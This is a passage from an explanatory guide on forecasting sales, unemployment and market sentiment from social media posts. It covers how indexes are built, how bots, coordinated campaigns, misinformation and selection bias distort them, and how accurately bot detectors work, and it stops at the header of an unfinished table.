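# Using social media data for business forecasts: bots, misinformation and confirmation bias

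## What a social media forecast is and what can contaminate it

A social media forecast is an estimate of a quantity, such as next month's sales of a product or this week's job losses, based on what people post online. In *The Power of Prediction with Social Media*, Schoen, Gayo-Avello and colleagues trace research on forecasting product sales this way to a 2005 study that compared blog posts with book sales over time. Companies, investors and economists have since tried the same with Twitter, Reddit and other platforms. They mostly want ordinary people's posts about their own lives and opinions, but they also collect adverts, jokes, false reports, and posts from automated accounts and organised campaigns.

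Unemployment insurance in the United States is a good first example. Every week the Department of Labor counts the people who have newly applied for benefits, called initial claims. The week ends on Saturday, and the department publishes the count the following Thursday. Meanwhile, some people who have lost their jobs write posts such as "I just lost my job". Lee, Tonneau and colleagues (2025), in *Can social media reliably estimate unemployment?*, counted such posts on Twitter (now X) and used the counts to estimate claims up to two weeks before the official figure came out.

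The target is the quantity the forecaster wants to know, here the weekly number of initial claims. A self-disclosure is a post in which people report a fact about themselves, such as a job loss. A nowcast is an estimate of the present or the very recent past, such as one released on the Friday of the week in question, and it is useful because it arrives before the official figure. An estimate made ten days before the week ends is a forecast in the strict sense, because the week has not yet begun. Researchers often use "forecast" for both, as Schoen and colleagues do in their survey of the field.

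### From posts to a forecast

A social media forecast starts with collecting posts. Lee and colleagues took users whose profiles gave a U.S. location, added other users those people mentioned, and ended up with 31.5 million accounts.

The next step is selecting the relevant posts, which is hard because few people are posting about losing a job at any given moment. Antenucci, Cafarella and colleagues (2014), in *Using Social Media to Measure Labor Market Flows*, searched 19.3 billion tweets and found 2.4 million that matched their phrases about job loss and unemployment, or roughly one in eight thousand. The simplest method is a list of phrases. Lee and colleagues tried a list of 75, and about 93 per cent of the tweets it picked out were real disclosures, but it found only 29 per cent of all disclosures. They also trained a classifier, JoblessBERT, on 8,838 hand-labelled tweets. It found 76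 per cent with no loss of accuracy, partly because it could recognise spellings like "neeeeeed a job" that a list would be unlikely to include.

The forecaster then turns the selected posts into an index, a number computed regularly from posts and fed into a forecast. Lee and colleagues used the percentage of active users in the past seven days who had disclosed that they were out of work. Because Twitter users are younger than the population, the researchers also reweighted the groups to match census figures for age, gender and state, a step called post-stratification. Suppose that people under 30 make up half of the sample but a fifth of the population, and that 0.6 per cent of them report a job loss, against 0.2 per cent of everyone else. The raw index is 0.4 per cent, and weighting the groups by their shares of the population lowers it to 0.28 per cent.

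An index can also measure mood. For *When the crowd speaks*, a 2026 European Central Bank working paper, Wagner and Metzler had a language model label more than eight million Reddit posts about investing as positive, negative or neutral. They gave more weight to posts with more upvotes and comments, compared each day's totals with those of the past year, and subtracted the negative score from the positive one.

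An index on its own is not yet a forecast. The last step combines it with past figures, and in the unemployment case the equation looks, in simplified form, like this:

claims this week = a + b × (claims last week) + c × (professional forecast) + d × (index)

Fitting the equation to past weeks gives the values of a, b, c and d. If d is close to zero, the index adds almost nothing to the other terms. The equation without its last term is the baseline, the best forecast available without social media data. The index is useful only if it improves on this baseline. That is difficult because claims usually change little from one week to the next, and professional forecasters publish their own estimates on Friday morning, before the week is over.

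A forecast should also be tested on data that played no part in building it, which is called an out-of-sample test. The Twitter data of Antenucci and colleagues contain about a billion different phrases of up to four words that appear at least twenty times, and with that many candidates some will match any series by luck. When they ranked phrases by how closely they followed weekly unemployment, none of the top hundred had a plausible connection to it. Lee and colleagues fitted their equation to 2016–2019 and tested it on 2020–2022. The usual score is the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared weekly error. Lower is better, and squaring gives large misses extra weight. Schoen and colleagues cite a survey of the field that found a considerable number of studies supported only by an explanation after the fact.

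### Who uses these forecasts

Investors are the most visible customers. In January 2026 Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, launched a service that turns Reddit conversations into real-time sentiment scores for particular companies and securities (Intercontinental Exchange, 2026). Its selling point is speed, since these conversations can otherwise take a long time to reach large investors. The company lists banks, asset managers and wealth managers as the intended users on its *Reddit signals and sentiment* page.

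Brand-monitoring firms offer retailers and manufacturers something similar. Brandwatch's *Measuring consumer confidence with social data* describes searches for posts in which people want to buy something or cancel a subscription. It suggests that online conversation might be an alternative to the consumer confidence index, with results by location and demographic group. Buyers should treat this suggestion with caution because Brandwatch sells the monitoring.

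Economists build their own social media indicators. *Measuring job loss during the pandemic recession in real time*, by Aizenman, Brennan and colleagues at the Federal Reserve, presents a daily job-loss indicator made from tweets. Academic interest has also grown fast. In *The many faces of social media in business and economics research*, Tumasjan (2023) counted two articles on social media in leading journals in 2008 and 250 in 2022. Market intelligence and share price prediction were among the main themes.

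Economists also value social media data for its speed. Two weeks after COVID-19 was declared a pandemic, weekly unemployment claims had risen from about 278,000 to nearly 6 million, and agencies without up-to-date figures could not process them in time. Posts provide local detail, including for cities with infrequent or irregular official figures. Researchers can also use old posts to study questions nobody thought to ask at the time, as Antenucci and colleagues did with job loss around Hurricane Sandy in 2012.

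Low cost was the other main attraction of social media data, but that advantage has weakened. Antenucci and colleagues had a sample of roughly a tenth of all tweets over 28 months. Lee and colleagues note that access to Twitter's data has become so much more restricted since 2023 that their own method would be hard to repeat in real time.

### What else gets into the index

Much contamination involves no bad faith. Antenucci and colleagues had to drop the phrase "lost work" because almost none of the tweets that matched it were about employment. Many were complaints about computer trouble, and some came from people happily lost in their work. They also found a spike in December 2012 in tweets containing "pink slip", American slang for a dismissal notice. They suspect that a footwear company's advertising campaign of the same name, featuring the football player Tom Brady, caused it.

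Single words work less well as search terms. In *Social Media as an Alternative to Surveys of Opinions About the Economy*, Conrad, Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues sorted tweets containing the word "jobs" and found that 28 per cent were about somebody's own job. Another 27 per cent were adverts, mostly from job-posting services, and 12 per cent were unrelated to employment, such as tweets about Steve Jobs or the television show *Dirty Jobs*. The rest were news, politics and links to articles.

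Other contaminants have names that anyone who builds or judges a forecast will meet:

- **Social bot:** an account that software runs, wholly or partly, while posting as if it were a user. Suppose a recruitment site sets up five hundred of them, each announcing that it "just lost my job" and adding a link. A phrase list would count five hundred newly unemployed people. Bots that never mention work matter too, since they swell the number of active users and so pull down the share who report a job loss.
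- **Coordinated campaign:** a group of accounts, automated or human, that act together while appearing independent. If thirty owners of a small company's shares agree to praise it on the same morning, a mood index rises as though thirty strangers had each come to like the company. The European Union's markets regulator, in ESMA's *Social media sentiment and retail trading behaviour* (2026), lists market abuse among the risks that come with investors' growing use of social media.
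- **Misinformation:** false or misleading content, whether or not the person who shares it knows that it is false. In May 2020 official figures put a week's claims in Connecticut at 298,680, up from 36,148, and a correction the next week brought the number down to 30,046. Anyone who passed on the first figure in good faith was spreading misinformation, and an index that counted mentions of "unemployment" would have gone up with every repeat. The index of self-disclosures that Lee and colleagues built shows no such spike.
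- **Confirmation bias:** the tendency to seek, believe and repeat what agrees with existing beliefs. People who own a share may upvote the posts that predict a rise and scroll past the others. An index that weights posts by upvotes, as Wagner and Metzler's does, would then give the hopeful posts extra influence. Every account could be genuine and every post sincere, so a search for bots would turn up nothing.

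### Noise and bias

Conrad and colleagues worked with a random sample of 500 "jobs" tweets a day. If the true share of personal tweets were 28 per cent every day, random sampling would still typically move the daily figure by about two percentage points in either direction. With 50,000 tweets a day, a hundred times as many, the typical error would shrink tenfold, to about 0.2 points. Errors like these are noise, which falls on both sides of the truth and largely cancels out as posts accumulate.

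Bias is error in a consistent direction, and collecting more posts does not reduce it. Antenucci and colleagues found about a third more tweets about unemployment in weeks when the government published its monthly jobs report, because people were discussing the report. More tweets would only have made the estimate of this bias more precise. The researchers estimated its size and subtracted it.

Noise and bias are not always easy to tell apart in practice. A few stray tweets about Steve Jobs each day are noise, but when a film about him opens, they all push the forecast in the same direction. Similarly, a thousand people repeating one rumour are closer to a single error counted a thousand times than to a thousand separate errors that might cancel out. A bias that never changes can be harmless. If Twitter users always reported job losses at half the rate of other people, the fitted value of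 d in the equation would be larger to compensate, and the forecast would be no worse. The bias causes problems when it changes, for example because a campaign starts after the forecaster has fitted the equation.

### Disagreement over the evidence

Researchers disagree about how much usable signal remains after cleaning, and a systematic review by Phillips, Dowling and colleagues found mixed results across many disciplines. Lee and colleagues argue that the signal survives. They say earlier methods caught too few of the relevant posts, from too unrepresentative a group of people, and that an index without those faults improved on the professional consensus in all three test years. Conrad and colleagues were much more pessimistic about a well-known early success, in which the tone of "jobs" tweets had followed surveys of consumer confidence from 2008 to 2011. The match then vanished, and sorting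 the tweets by topic did not bring it back. Small changes in the smoothing or the time lag could also alter the result considerably, and they concluded that there was no evidence of anything more than chance. They add that the job-loss index of Antenucci and colleagues, which had followed unemployment claims closely, drifted away from them from mid-2014. Others think online data are useful only as an addition to sources such as surveys and official series. Conrad and colleagues describe one such study, in which Smith and Gustafson added visits to candidates' Wikipedia pages to the polls for about a hundred US Senate races and predicted the results better than the polls and other standard indicators did by themselves. A retailer who took this view would keep its own sales history as the main input and test only whether posts reduce the remaining error.

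## Choosing what to forecast and working out how contamination distorts it

The choice of what to forecast determines much of the trouble that fake and misleading posts will cause, even before the data is cleaned. In *Whom Should We Sense in "Social Sensing"*, An and Weber (2015) studied which Twitter users provide the best data for a nowcast, using flu and unemployment as test cases. Both change often enough to be worth tracking, many people tweet about them, and the US government publishes reliable figures for both. An and Weber also expected little astroturfing, or coordinated campaigning, on either topic.

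That last expectation depends on both the subject of the posts and how the forecaster uses them. Most indexes count self-disclosures, average people's opinions, or measure how much attention something gets, and these measures differ a good deal in who would want to fake them.

### Who would fake it

Few people gain from making national unemployment look higher than it is, so few have a reason to fake posts saying "I just lost my job". A trader betting on Thursday's jobless claims figure might, or a political campaign just before an election. More people have a reason to distort sales forecasts. If a forecaster counts posts such as "just bought the new headphones", the maker and its marketing agency gain from inventing buyers, and a rival gains from inventing people who returned theirs.

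Data from self-disclosures is also distorted by what people choose not to post. An and Weber expected people to be more willing to tweet about having flu than about being fired. In their 2014 data, the weekly number of people tweeting about flu had a correlation of 0.88 with official flu figures, while the number tweeting about unemployment had a correlation of 0.54 with new benefit claims. They give stigma as one possible explanation for the difference, along with poor search phrases and the fact that Twitter users were better off than average.

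An average of opinions is much more exposed to manipulation, because nearly everyone with an interest in a company or product wants to move it. Shareholders want it to rise, short sellers want it to fall, and the company can use its marketing budget to raise it. An and Weber avoided opinion partly because of campaigns and partly because researchers often have no reliable series of true opinions to compare the average with. A retailer who uses opinion to forecast sales can at least check the forecast against actual sales. If the forecast fails, though, the retailer cannot easily tell whether the measured mood was wrong or mood had stopped driving sales.

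A count of mentions is the easiest index to build and probably the easiest to fake, because praise, complaints, jokes and spam all count equally and fake posts do not have to be believable. Someone promoting a cheap share gains from any mention, and scammers with no interest in a popular product gain by attaching its name to unrelated links. Genuine mentions also rise for reasons unrelated to the forecast target. A product recall, for example, brings many mentions and few sales.

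However, automated posts are not always contamination. An and Weber give the example of cinemas that tweet their daily programme. The number of cinemas showing a film might predict that day's ticket sales better than anything the audience writes, even if software sent every tweet.

### Counting accounts instead of posts

Suppose 2,000 people each mention a product once on an ordinary day. Someone then runs ten accounts that each mention it 200 times. The number of posts doubles to 4,000, but the number of accounts rises only to 2,010. To double the number of accounts, the faker would need 2,000 fake ones and would have to keep them running while the platform tried to remove them.

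An and Weber counted distinct users per week for this reason, and reported that it gave steadier results than counting tweets and guarded against simple spam. In ordinary data, this changes the counts very little. After basic spam removal, their 145,780 tweets about unemployment came from 139,300 different users, so nearly everyone had posted only once. Counting accounts also limits the influence of real people who post about the same thing all day, but it doesn't stop a faker who can buy thousands of accounts.

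### How bots move the index

For an index that is a share of accounts, the effect of bots fits in one line. Let b be the share of active accounts that are bots (not the coefficient on last week's claims, which had the same letter in the forecasting equation). Let p be the rate of self-disclosure among people and q the rate among bots. The index, m, is then

m = (1 − b)p + bq

If p is 0.4 per cent, b is 10 per cent and the bots never mention work, so that q = 0, the index is 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.36 per cent. It is a tenth too low every week, and the fitted equation corrects for this by making the coefficient on the index about 11 per cent larger. Bots that claim at a steady rate to have lost jobs are just as harmless, because bq is then a fixed number and the constant in the equation absorbs it.

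Contamination distorts the forecast when b or q changes after the model is fitted. In every row below, the rate among people stays at 0.4 per cent and nobody's employment changes.

| Situation | b | q | Index | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent bots, as during fitting | 10% | 0 | 0.36% | none |
| The same bots begin to claim job losses | 10% | 1% | 0.46% | up 28% |
| More silent bots arrive | 25% | 0 | 0.30% | down 17% |
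| The platform deletes most of the bots | 2% | 0 | 0.39% | up 9% |

A steady bot share of 40 per cent would put the index at 0.24 per cent and only make the forecast somewhat less precise, whereas a move from 10 to 25 per cent produces a false fall in unemployment. In the last row, the platform gets better at removing bots, which produces a false rise. Changes to the forecaster's own bot detector also distort the index. Fitting the model corrects for a detector that misses a constant fraction of bots, but retraining the detector halfway through the year makes the index jump.

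In a sample of a million active accounts, the false rise of 28 per cent takes only 1,000 bot posts. With b = 10 per cent, the sample contains 100,000 bots, and with q = 1 per cent, 1,000 of them post once during the week. The forecaster would read this as a rise in the true rate from 0.4 to 0.51 per cent. People have few motives to fake job-loss posts, but the normal rate is so low that a campaign can move the index a long way.

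The same formula works for opinion if p and q stand for average tone on a scale from −1 to 1. If people's average tone is a mildly favourable 0.1 and a tenth of accounts are neutral bots, the index is 0.09. If those bots switch to pure praise, it rises to 0.19. The formula doesn't work for a raw count of mentions, which isn't divided by a total, so there is no limit to how much bots can add.

In practice b is hard to know. When An and Weber had people look up a sample of the accounts that had tweeted about flu, about 22 per cent no longer existed, often because Twitter had suspended them. Some of those users will have left by choice, so this figure doesn't estimate the bot share, but it suggests that the mix of accounts behind an index can change a good deal.

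### Random error and the flattened line

Suppose there are no bots. The true rate at which people report a job loss averages 0.4 per cent and typically differs from that average by about 0.04 percentage points in a given week. In a sample of 25,000 active users, about 100 report a job loss in an average week, and chance typically moves that number by about ten either way, or 0.04 points. Chance therefore accounts for half of the variation in the index, and real changes in the rate account for the rest.

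A line fitted to such data is too flat. Some of the index's highest weeks are high only by luck, and claims in those weeks are ordinary, so the fitted line has to compromise between real movements and accidental ones. In the simplest case, with the index as the only input, the size of the effect is

fitted coefficient = true coefficient × (variance of the true rate) ÷ (variance of the true rate + variance of the error)

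Here the random error halves the coefficient. With 2.5 million users the error would be about 0.004 points, and the coefficient would be only 1 per cent too small. When the equation also contains last week's claims, that term usually picks up some of the weight the index has lost. A small coefficient on the index can therefore mean either that the posts are uninformative or that there are too few of them.

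If the index stays equally noisy, the flattened coefficient is the right one for forecasting, because a forecast should respond less to a noisy signal. It is no longer right if the amount of noise changes between fitting and use. *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings* (Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues, 2019) discusses the same problem in medicine, where a prediction model can do worse on new patients because their test came from a different manufacturer. If someone fitted an equation on 2.5 million accounts and then continued with only 25,000 after losing access to the rest, the coefficient would be about twice as large as it should be, and the forecast would overreact to sampling error.

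### When more data does not help

No number of users removes the bias that comes from who chooses to be on the platform. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact expression for that error:

average in the data − average in the population = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

In this formula, f is the share of the population that the data cover, and σ is the standard deviation of the population's answers, which measures how much they differ. The correlation between being in the data and giving a particular answer is ρ. If people who have lost their jobs are a little more likely than others to be on the platform, ρ is slightly above zero.

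The identity follows from algebra and holds without assumptions about how people came to be in the data. Each person in the population gets a marker of 1 if they are in the data and 0 if they are not. The average in the data minus the population average equals the covariance between this marker and the answer, divided by f. That covariance is ρ times the standard deviations of the marker and the answer, and the marker's standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing by f gives the expression above.

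Suppose f = 0.1, which in a country of 330 million people means 33 million users, and ρ = 0.005. The square root is 3. For a yes-or-no fact that is true of 0.4 per cent of people, such as having lost a job, σ is about 0.063. Multiplying the three gives an error of roughly 0.095 percentage points, so the estimate is 0.495 per cent when the true figure is 0.4. This tiny correlation means that 0.495 per cent of users have lost a job, against about 0.39 per cent of everyone else. A gap like that would surprise nobody, but it makes the estimate almost a quarter too high.

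Meng also works out the size of a random sample that would estimate the level about as accurately. It is f/(1 − f) divided by ρ², which here is 0.111 × 40,000, or about 4,400 people. The large number of users makes the estimate look more precise than it is, which Meng describes as "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". The usual formula for a random sample of 33 million would give a standard error of about 0.001 points, but the real error is some ninety times that.

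A correlation of 0.005 is realistic. Meng found a correlation of almost exactly −0.005 for reported votes for Donald Trump in a large survey of the 2016 US election, meaning that Trump's voters were slightly less likely to take part. With a correlation of that size, answers from 1 per cent of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, are about as informative as a random sample of 400.

ρ cannot be calculated from the data alone, because everyone in the data has the same marker. The calculation needs an outside figure for the truth, such as an election result. This is a strong practical reason to choose a target with a regular official count or, for a business, one that appears in its own records. Once the truth is known for some past period, the forecaster may be able to apply the correction to later ones. Chooi (2026) did this for the 2024 presidential election in *The Persistent Non-Response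 Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*. Among people confirmed to have voted, the correlation for Trump voters was −0.0030, against Meng's −0.0045 eight years earlier. Correcting each state's 2024 figure with the 2016 value cut the RMSE for Trump's vote share from 13 percentage points to 5. Chooi warns that this worked because the two elections had similar correlations, and that it could fail if the survey changes how it finds respondents.

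Meng's identity holds only where the recorded answers can be trusted, so false claims and bots need the mixing formula instead. Selection error and contamination can partly cancel. If 0.495 per cent of real users have lost a job and a tenth of accounts are silent bots, the index is about 0.446 per cent, which is closer to the true rate of 0.4 per cent. Removing the bots would make the level less accurate, but it would still be worth doing if the bot share is likely to change.

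### The vaccine surveys

Official vaccination records gave researchers a rare chance to measure these distortions in very large surveys. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys with the government's count of adults who had received a first dose. Carnegie Mellon University ran one of them with Facebook, which invited its users to take part, and collected about 250,000 responses a week. By May 2021 that survey overstated uptake by 17 percentage points, and the Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey, with about 75,000 responses every two weeks, overstated it by 14.

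The third survey, by Axios and Ipsos, had only about 1,000 responses per round. Its estimate was about 4 points too high in mid-May, but the official figure fell within its margin of error in ten of eleven rounds. Ipsos recruits its panel by post from a list of addresses and gives internet access to members who have none. By Meng's method, the 250,000 weekly Facebook responses in April 2021 were as informative as a random sample of fewer than ten people.

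Education explains part of the error. People without a college degree were less likely to be vaccinated, and their share of the Facebook survey was nearly 20 points too low, which weighting by age and gender did not correct. The Household Pulse survey did reweight for education and race, but its estimate was still more than ten points too high in late May. Smaller surveys can be wrong too, as two of three other small or medium-sized surveys that Bradley and colleagues checked were also inaccurate. All of these surveys asked people directly whether they were vaccinated. An index of posts is also affected by who uses the platform, and it depends on which of those users choose to post.

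In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) responded to criticism of the Facebook survey, which they helped to run. They accepted that it overstated vaccination but argued that accuracy about the level was the wrong test. They had built the survey to detect changes quickly and locally, which they said a constant or slowly changing bias does not prevent. Bradley and colleagues had already objected that the errors grew over time, so the survey overstated the trend as well as the level.

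Reinhart and Tibshirani answer with a small model in which the error grows even though nobody's behaviour towards the survey changes. The population has two equal groups, and people in the second are half as likely to be vaccinated and a quarter as likely to respond, so four in five responses come from the first group. Early on, 20 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second are vaccinated, so the true rate is 15 per cent and the survey estimate is 18. Later, at 80 and 40 per cent, the true rate is 60 per cent and the estimate is 72. The gap has grown from 3 points to 12, but because the survey is a fifth too high both times, a fitted coefficient would correct the error completely.

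In the actual data, the survey's bias was stable enough to be useful for the first months of 2021, but in April and May the relationship between the survey and the official count began to shift. Reinhart and Tibshirani suggest that vaccine-hesitant people may have become more willing to respond, or that the official figures had begun to include children, whom the survey did not cover. A forecaster could not have known in advance how long the stable period would last. The errors in German surveys also changed direction. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 surveys with official vaccination rates for people aged 18 to 59. Of the 29 statistically significant misses, 24 were overestimates, but seven of the eight surveys that began before July 2021 were too low. These were different surveys, so some of the reversal may come from their designs.

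### Forecasting the level or the change

*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) quantifies the operators' defence by estimating how large a random sample would have been as accurate as the Facebook survey. For the level of vaccination in the United States, the median answer was 15 people. For the change from one week to the next, it was 10,113. In India, where the survey collected about 25,000 responses a week, the corresponding figures were 2 and 1,922. Although the American survey still overstated the rise between February and May 2021, at about 56 percentage points against an official figure of about 46, it was much more useful for tracking weekly changes than for estimating the level.

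Using changes instead of levels can also limit the error that bots cause. If the share of silent bots rises from 10 to 25 per cent and stays there, an index in levels will be 17 per cent too low every week until someone notices and refits the equation, whereas an index of weekly changes will be distorted only in the week of the rise.

Forecasting weekly changes adds noise, because subtracting one week's index from the next combines the random errors of both. With 25,000 users, the typical error grows from 0.04 points to nearly 0.06, and the real weekly change is often smaller than that. Forecasting changes therefore suits someone who has millions of accounts and reason to fear a shift in who runs them. With a small sample and a stable mix of accounts, forecasting the level is usually better.

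## Finding automated accounts and deciding what to remove

Bots do a forecast little harm if their share of the data stays steady, but they can do a lot if it changes. Removing them can limit the harm, but every detection method misses some bots and removes some real people by mistake. How much to remove depends on which bots are in the data and how reliably a detector can identify them.

### Kinds of bot

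The simplest bots are feeds, accounts that automatically publish headlines, weather, job adverts or prices. Many openly describe themselves as software. They have little effect on a job-loss index, but a much larger one when they post about what an index measures. Mozetič, Gabrovšek and Kralj Novak (2018), in *Forex trading and Twitter*, collected almost 15 million tweets about the euro and the US dollar from 2014 to 2016. More than half of the accounts belonged to individuals, but trading robots, which post messages such as "Closed Buy", produced by far the most tweets. Almost all of the robots' tweets amounted to "buy" or "sell" rather than "hold", so an average over all tweets would mostly have reflected the robots' posts.

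Spam accounts exist to spread links. *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (Hays, Schutzman and colleagues, 2023) describes collections of known spam accounts that promoted job offers, Amazon products and a mobile app. The job spam would inflate a count of tweets about jobs, and the Amazon spam would add mentions of a product without adding buyers.

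Fake followers are accounts sold in bulk to make a customer look popular. They don't need to post, so they have little effect on a count of posts or of people posting. They do matter in an index that weights people by their number of followers. Someone with 200 real followers who buys 20,000 fake ones will count about a hundred times as much as before.

In the newest kind of automated account, a language model writes as an invented person with a name, a job and opinions. Elmas (2026), in *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*, notes that language models have made convincing bots almost free, while X's ad revenue sharing rewards accounts that attract attention. These personas can announce a lost job or praise a pair of headphones in different words each time, so a search for repeated text will not find them. They do the most damage to indexes built from self-disclosures, which otherwise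 attract few fakes.

Many accounts don't fit any of these descriptions neatly. For example, a shop may schedule its adverts but answer customers by hand, and researchers disagree about whether such an account is a bot.

### How many there are

Varol, Ferrara and colleagues (2017) estimated in *Online Human-Bot Interactions* that between 9 and 15 per cent of active Twitter accounts were bots, which is the figure people quote most often. They collected about a tenth of public tweets for three months from October 2015 and kept some 14 million English-language accounts that had tweeted at least once a day on average. The estimate was 9 per cent when they trained their detector only on bots caught years earlier, and as high as 15 per cent when they trained it on newer accounts that volunteers had labelled by hand. They thought even 15 per cent might be too low, because a sophisticated enough bot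 would have fooled the volunteers too.

Twitter's own figures were lower. It told the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2014 that bots made up 5 to 8.5 per cent of its users, and its 2021 annual report put spam and false accounts at about 5 per cent. Elon Musk, who cited bots as his reason for trying to back out of buying the company in 2022, claimed the share could be as high as 20 per cent. Yan, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity*, point out that both sides had a stake in the answer. A survey of published research, *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022), found estimates from about 9 to 21 per cent, with an average near 12.5, but these count all accounts that spam, including those run by people.

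Researchers still cite the old estimate that 9 to 15 per cent of Twitter accounts are bots. *A Comparative Analysis of Transformer Models in Social Bot Detection* (2025) gives it as the estimate for 2017, while Wang, Lin and Wang (2026), in *TRACE-Bot*, cite the same range in the present tense. The estimate predates both Twitter's change of owner and cheap language models. A new count is hard to make because the company now restricts access to its data. For Reddit, *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem* (2026) reports that the number of active bot accounts peaked during the COVID-19 pandemic and has been falling since early 2022. Such a count includes only the accounts that researchers recognise as bots, so it could miss a rise in well-disguised personas.

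Companies that sell protection against bots also publish figures, which a forecaster should read as sellers' claims. Many of these figures measure web traffic, which includes visits by search engines' indexing programs and has no fixed relation to the share of accounts that are bots.

The platform-wide share of bots is only a rough guide, because a forecaster works with the accounts that discuss one subject. Eminente, Artime and De Domenico (2022), in *Interplay between exogenous triggers and endogenous behavioral changes in contagion processes*, studied tweets about COVID-19 vaccines from accounts that shared their location. A detector had marked about 30 per cent of these users as bots, at least twice the platform-wide estimate. Either bots were unusually common among these accounts or the detector marked many people by mistake, and we can't tell which from the percentage alone.

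### How a detector works

Most detectors learn from examples. Researchers gather accounts they believe to be bots and accounts they believe to be people, then describe each one with a list of numbers called features. Varol and colleagues' system, later named Botometer and for years the best-known public detector, used 1,150 features. It took up to 200 of an account's latest tweets and 100 tweets that mentioned it, and calculated features of several sorts:

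- **The account:** its age, the number of digits in its name, how many followers it has and whether it still uses the default picture.
- **The text:** the length of the tweets, the mix of verbs and nouns, and the emotional tone.
- **Timing:** the gaps between tweets, retweets and mentions.
- **The network:** who retweets and mentions whom, and what the accounts around it are like.

The program then builds a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions, such as "is the account less than 60 days old?", that it uses to classify an account as a bot or not. One tree makes many mistakes, so Botometer's early versions built a hundred, each from a slightly different selection of the data. The score is the share of trees that classify the account as a bot. Many users took a score of 0.7 to mean a 70 per cent chance that the account was a bot. Yang, Varol and colleagues (2024), in *Social Bots*,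 say this mistake was so common that they changed the display to a scale from zero to five.

When the team tested each type of feature alone, account and text features did best. Timing features are useful because they do not depend on language. According to the review *Bots and Misinformation Spread on Social Media*, bots write fewer original tweets than people, retweet far more and leave shorter gaps between tweets. People also change their behaviour during a session. Network features have become less useful because some groups of bots now build connections that look like those of ordinary users.

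Another type of detector looks for groups of accounts that behave alike and needs no labelled examples. The researcher chooses a measure of similarity, such as how often two accounts share the same link within a minute of each other, calculates it for every pair, and uses a clustering program to sort the accounts into groups. Four hundred accounts that post the same twenty links in the same order are probably under one person's control, even if each account looks ordinary on its own. Fans of a band can also act alike, however, so finding out what a group is doing takes further work, which belongs with the study of coordinated campaigns.

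### How often detectors are wrong

Researchers usually report a detector's quality as the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen bot gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1. Varol and colleagues' detector reached 0.95 on the kind of bots it was trained on and 0.85 on newer, hand-labelled accounts. Adding the new accounts to its training data raised its AUC to 0.94. The labels were uncertain, since two volunteers labelling the same account agreed only 75 per cent of the time.

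Hays and colleagues found that detectors do so well on the standard collections of labelled accounts because many of the collections are too easy. In one widely used collection, a single yes-or-no question separated people from bots with 98 per cent accuracy. One such question was whether the account had used the word "earthquake", which worked because the human accounts came from an earlier project on natural disasters. In another collection, asking whether Twitter had verified the account gave 82 per cent accuracy. A detector that learns these questions has learned how the data were assembled, and it will be of little use on other data.

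Hays and colleagues trained a bot detector on all the collections but one and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for ten collections. They scored it by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bots and the share of people it identifies correctly, so guessing gives 0.5. In six of the ten tests, the detector scored between 0.52 and 0.57. The higher scores were mostly on collections that shared accounts or collection methods with the training data. The detector scored 0.56 on a collection of accounts that tweeted heavily about stocks, the most relevant test for forecasting share prices.

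Larger datasets do not necessarily solve this. TwiBot-22 has a million accounts, far too many to label by hand, so its labels combine eight hand-written rules with the classifications of seven existing detectors. A new detector that does well on TwiBot-22 has partly learned to reproduce those classifications.

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested Botometer on cases that should have been simple. Their known people included members of the US Congress and the German parliament, and their known bots were mostly accounts that described themselves as bots. They also used accounts labelled by Varol's volunteers. They fetched every account's score daily for three months in 2019, then resampled the data so that bots made up 15 per cent of accounts, the highest 2017 estimate for Twitter. Botometer had a respectable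 AUC of 0.85, but at a cut-off of 0.76, which an earlier study of German politics had used, 41 per cent of the accounts it called bots were people, and it missed about 80 per cent of the real bots. When the German politicians were the human accounts, 76 per cent of the accounts it called bots were people.

The scores also changed over the three months, and 27 per cent of the self-described bots crossed the cut-off at least once, as did 7 per cent of the German politicians. The date on which a forecaster runs the tool therefore affects which accounts get removed. Botometer's developers replied that some of the politicians might have used automation. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked the 27 politicians above the cut-off by hand and found that one had linked her Facebook account to Twitter, while most of the others had hardly posted. They acknowledge that the next version of Botometer performed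 better. The original Botometer service stopped in the summer of 2023 when Twitter restricted access, and the version that returned in 2024 supplies only past scores.

Language models make the old tests even less informative. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) argues that standard tests make detectors look better than they are, because they compare bots with randomly chosen people, most of whom post very little. The paper recommends comparing bots with busy but harmless users, training on one election and testing on current discussion, or training on X and testing on Mastodon. These tests show how often detectors fail when the personas change. A language model can also serve as the detector. It reads text well but tends to miss clues outside the text, such as dozens of accounts becoming active at the same moment. Wang and colleagues designed TRACE-Bot, which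 combines an account's text with its behaviour, to detect bots that use language models. Elmas reports a proposal to rely on an account's history, which is harder to fake than a well-written post.

### How many people go with the bots

Suppose a forecaster has 100,000 accounts, of which 10 per cent are bots, and a detector that catches 90 per cent of bots and wrongly flags 5 per cent of people. It removes 9,000 bots and 4,500 people, so a third of the removed accounts are real. If only 2 per cent of the accounts are bots, the same detector removes 1,800 bots and 4,900 people, so about 73 per cent of the removed accounts are real. The share rises because there are far fewer bots to catch and slightly more people to flag wrongly.

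The table adds two cases with error rates from the research. Varol and colleagues measured a false alarm rate of 15 per cent and a miss rate of 11 per cent. These rates are probably pessimistic, because their test deliberately included many accounts that were hard to classify. The last row applies Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's simulation to 100,000 accounts.

| Case | Bots removed | People removed | People as share of removed | Bots as share of what is left |
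|---|---|---|---|---|
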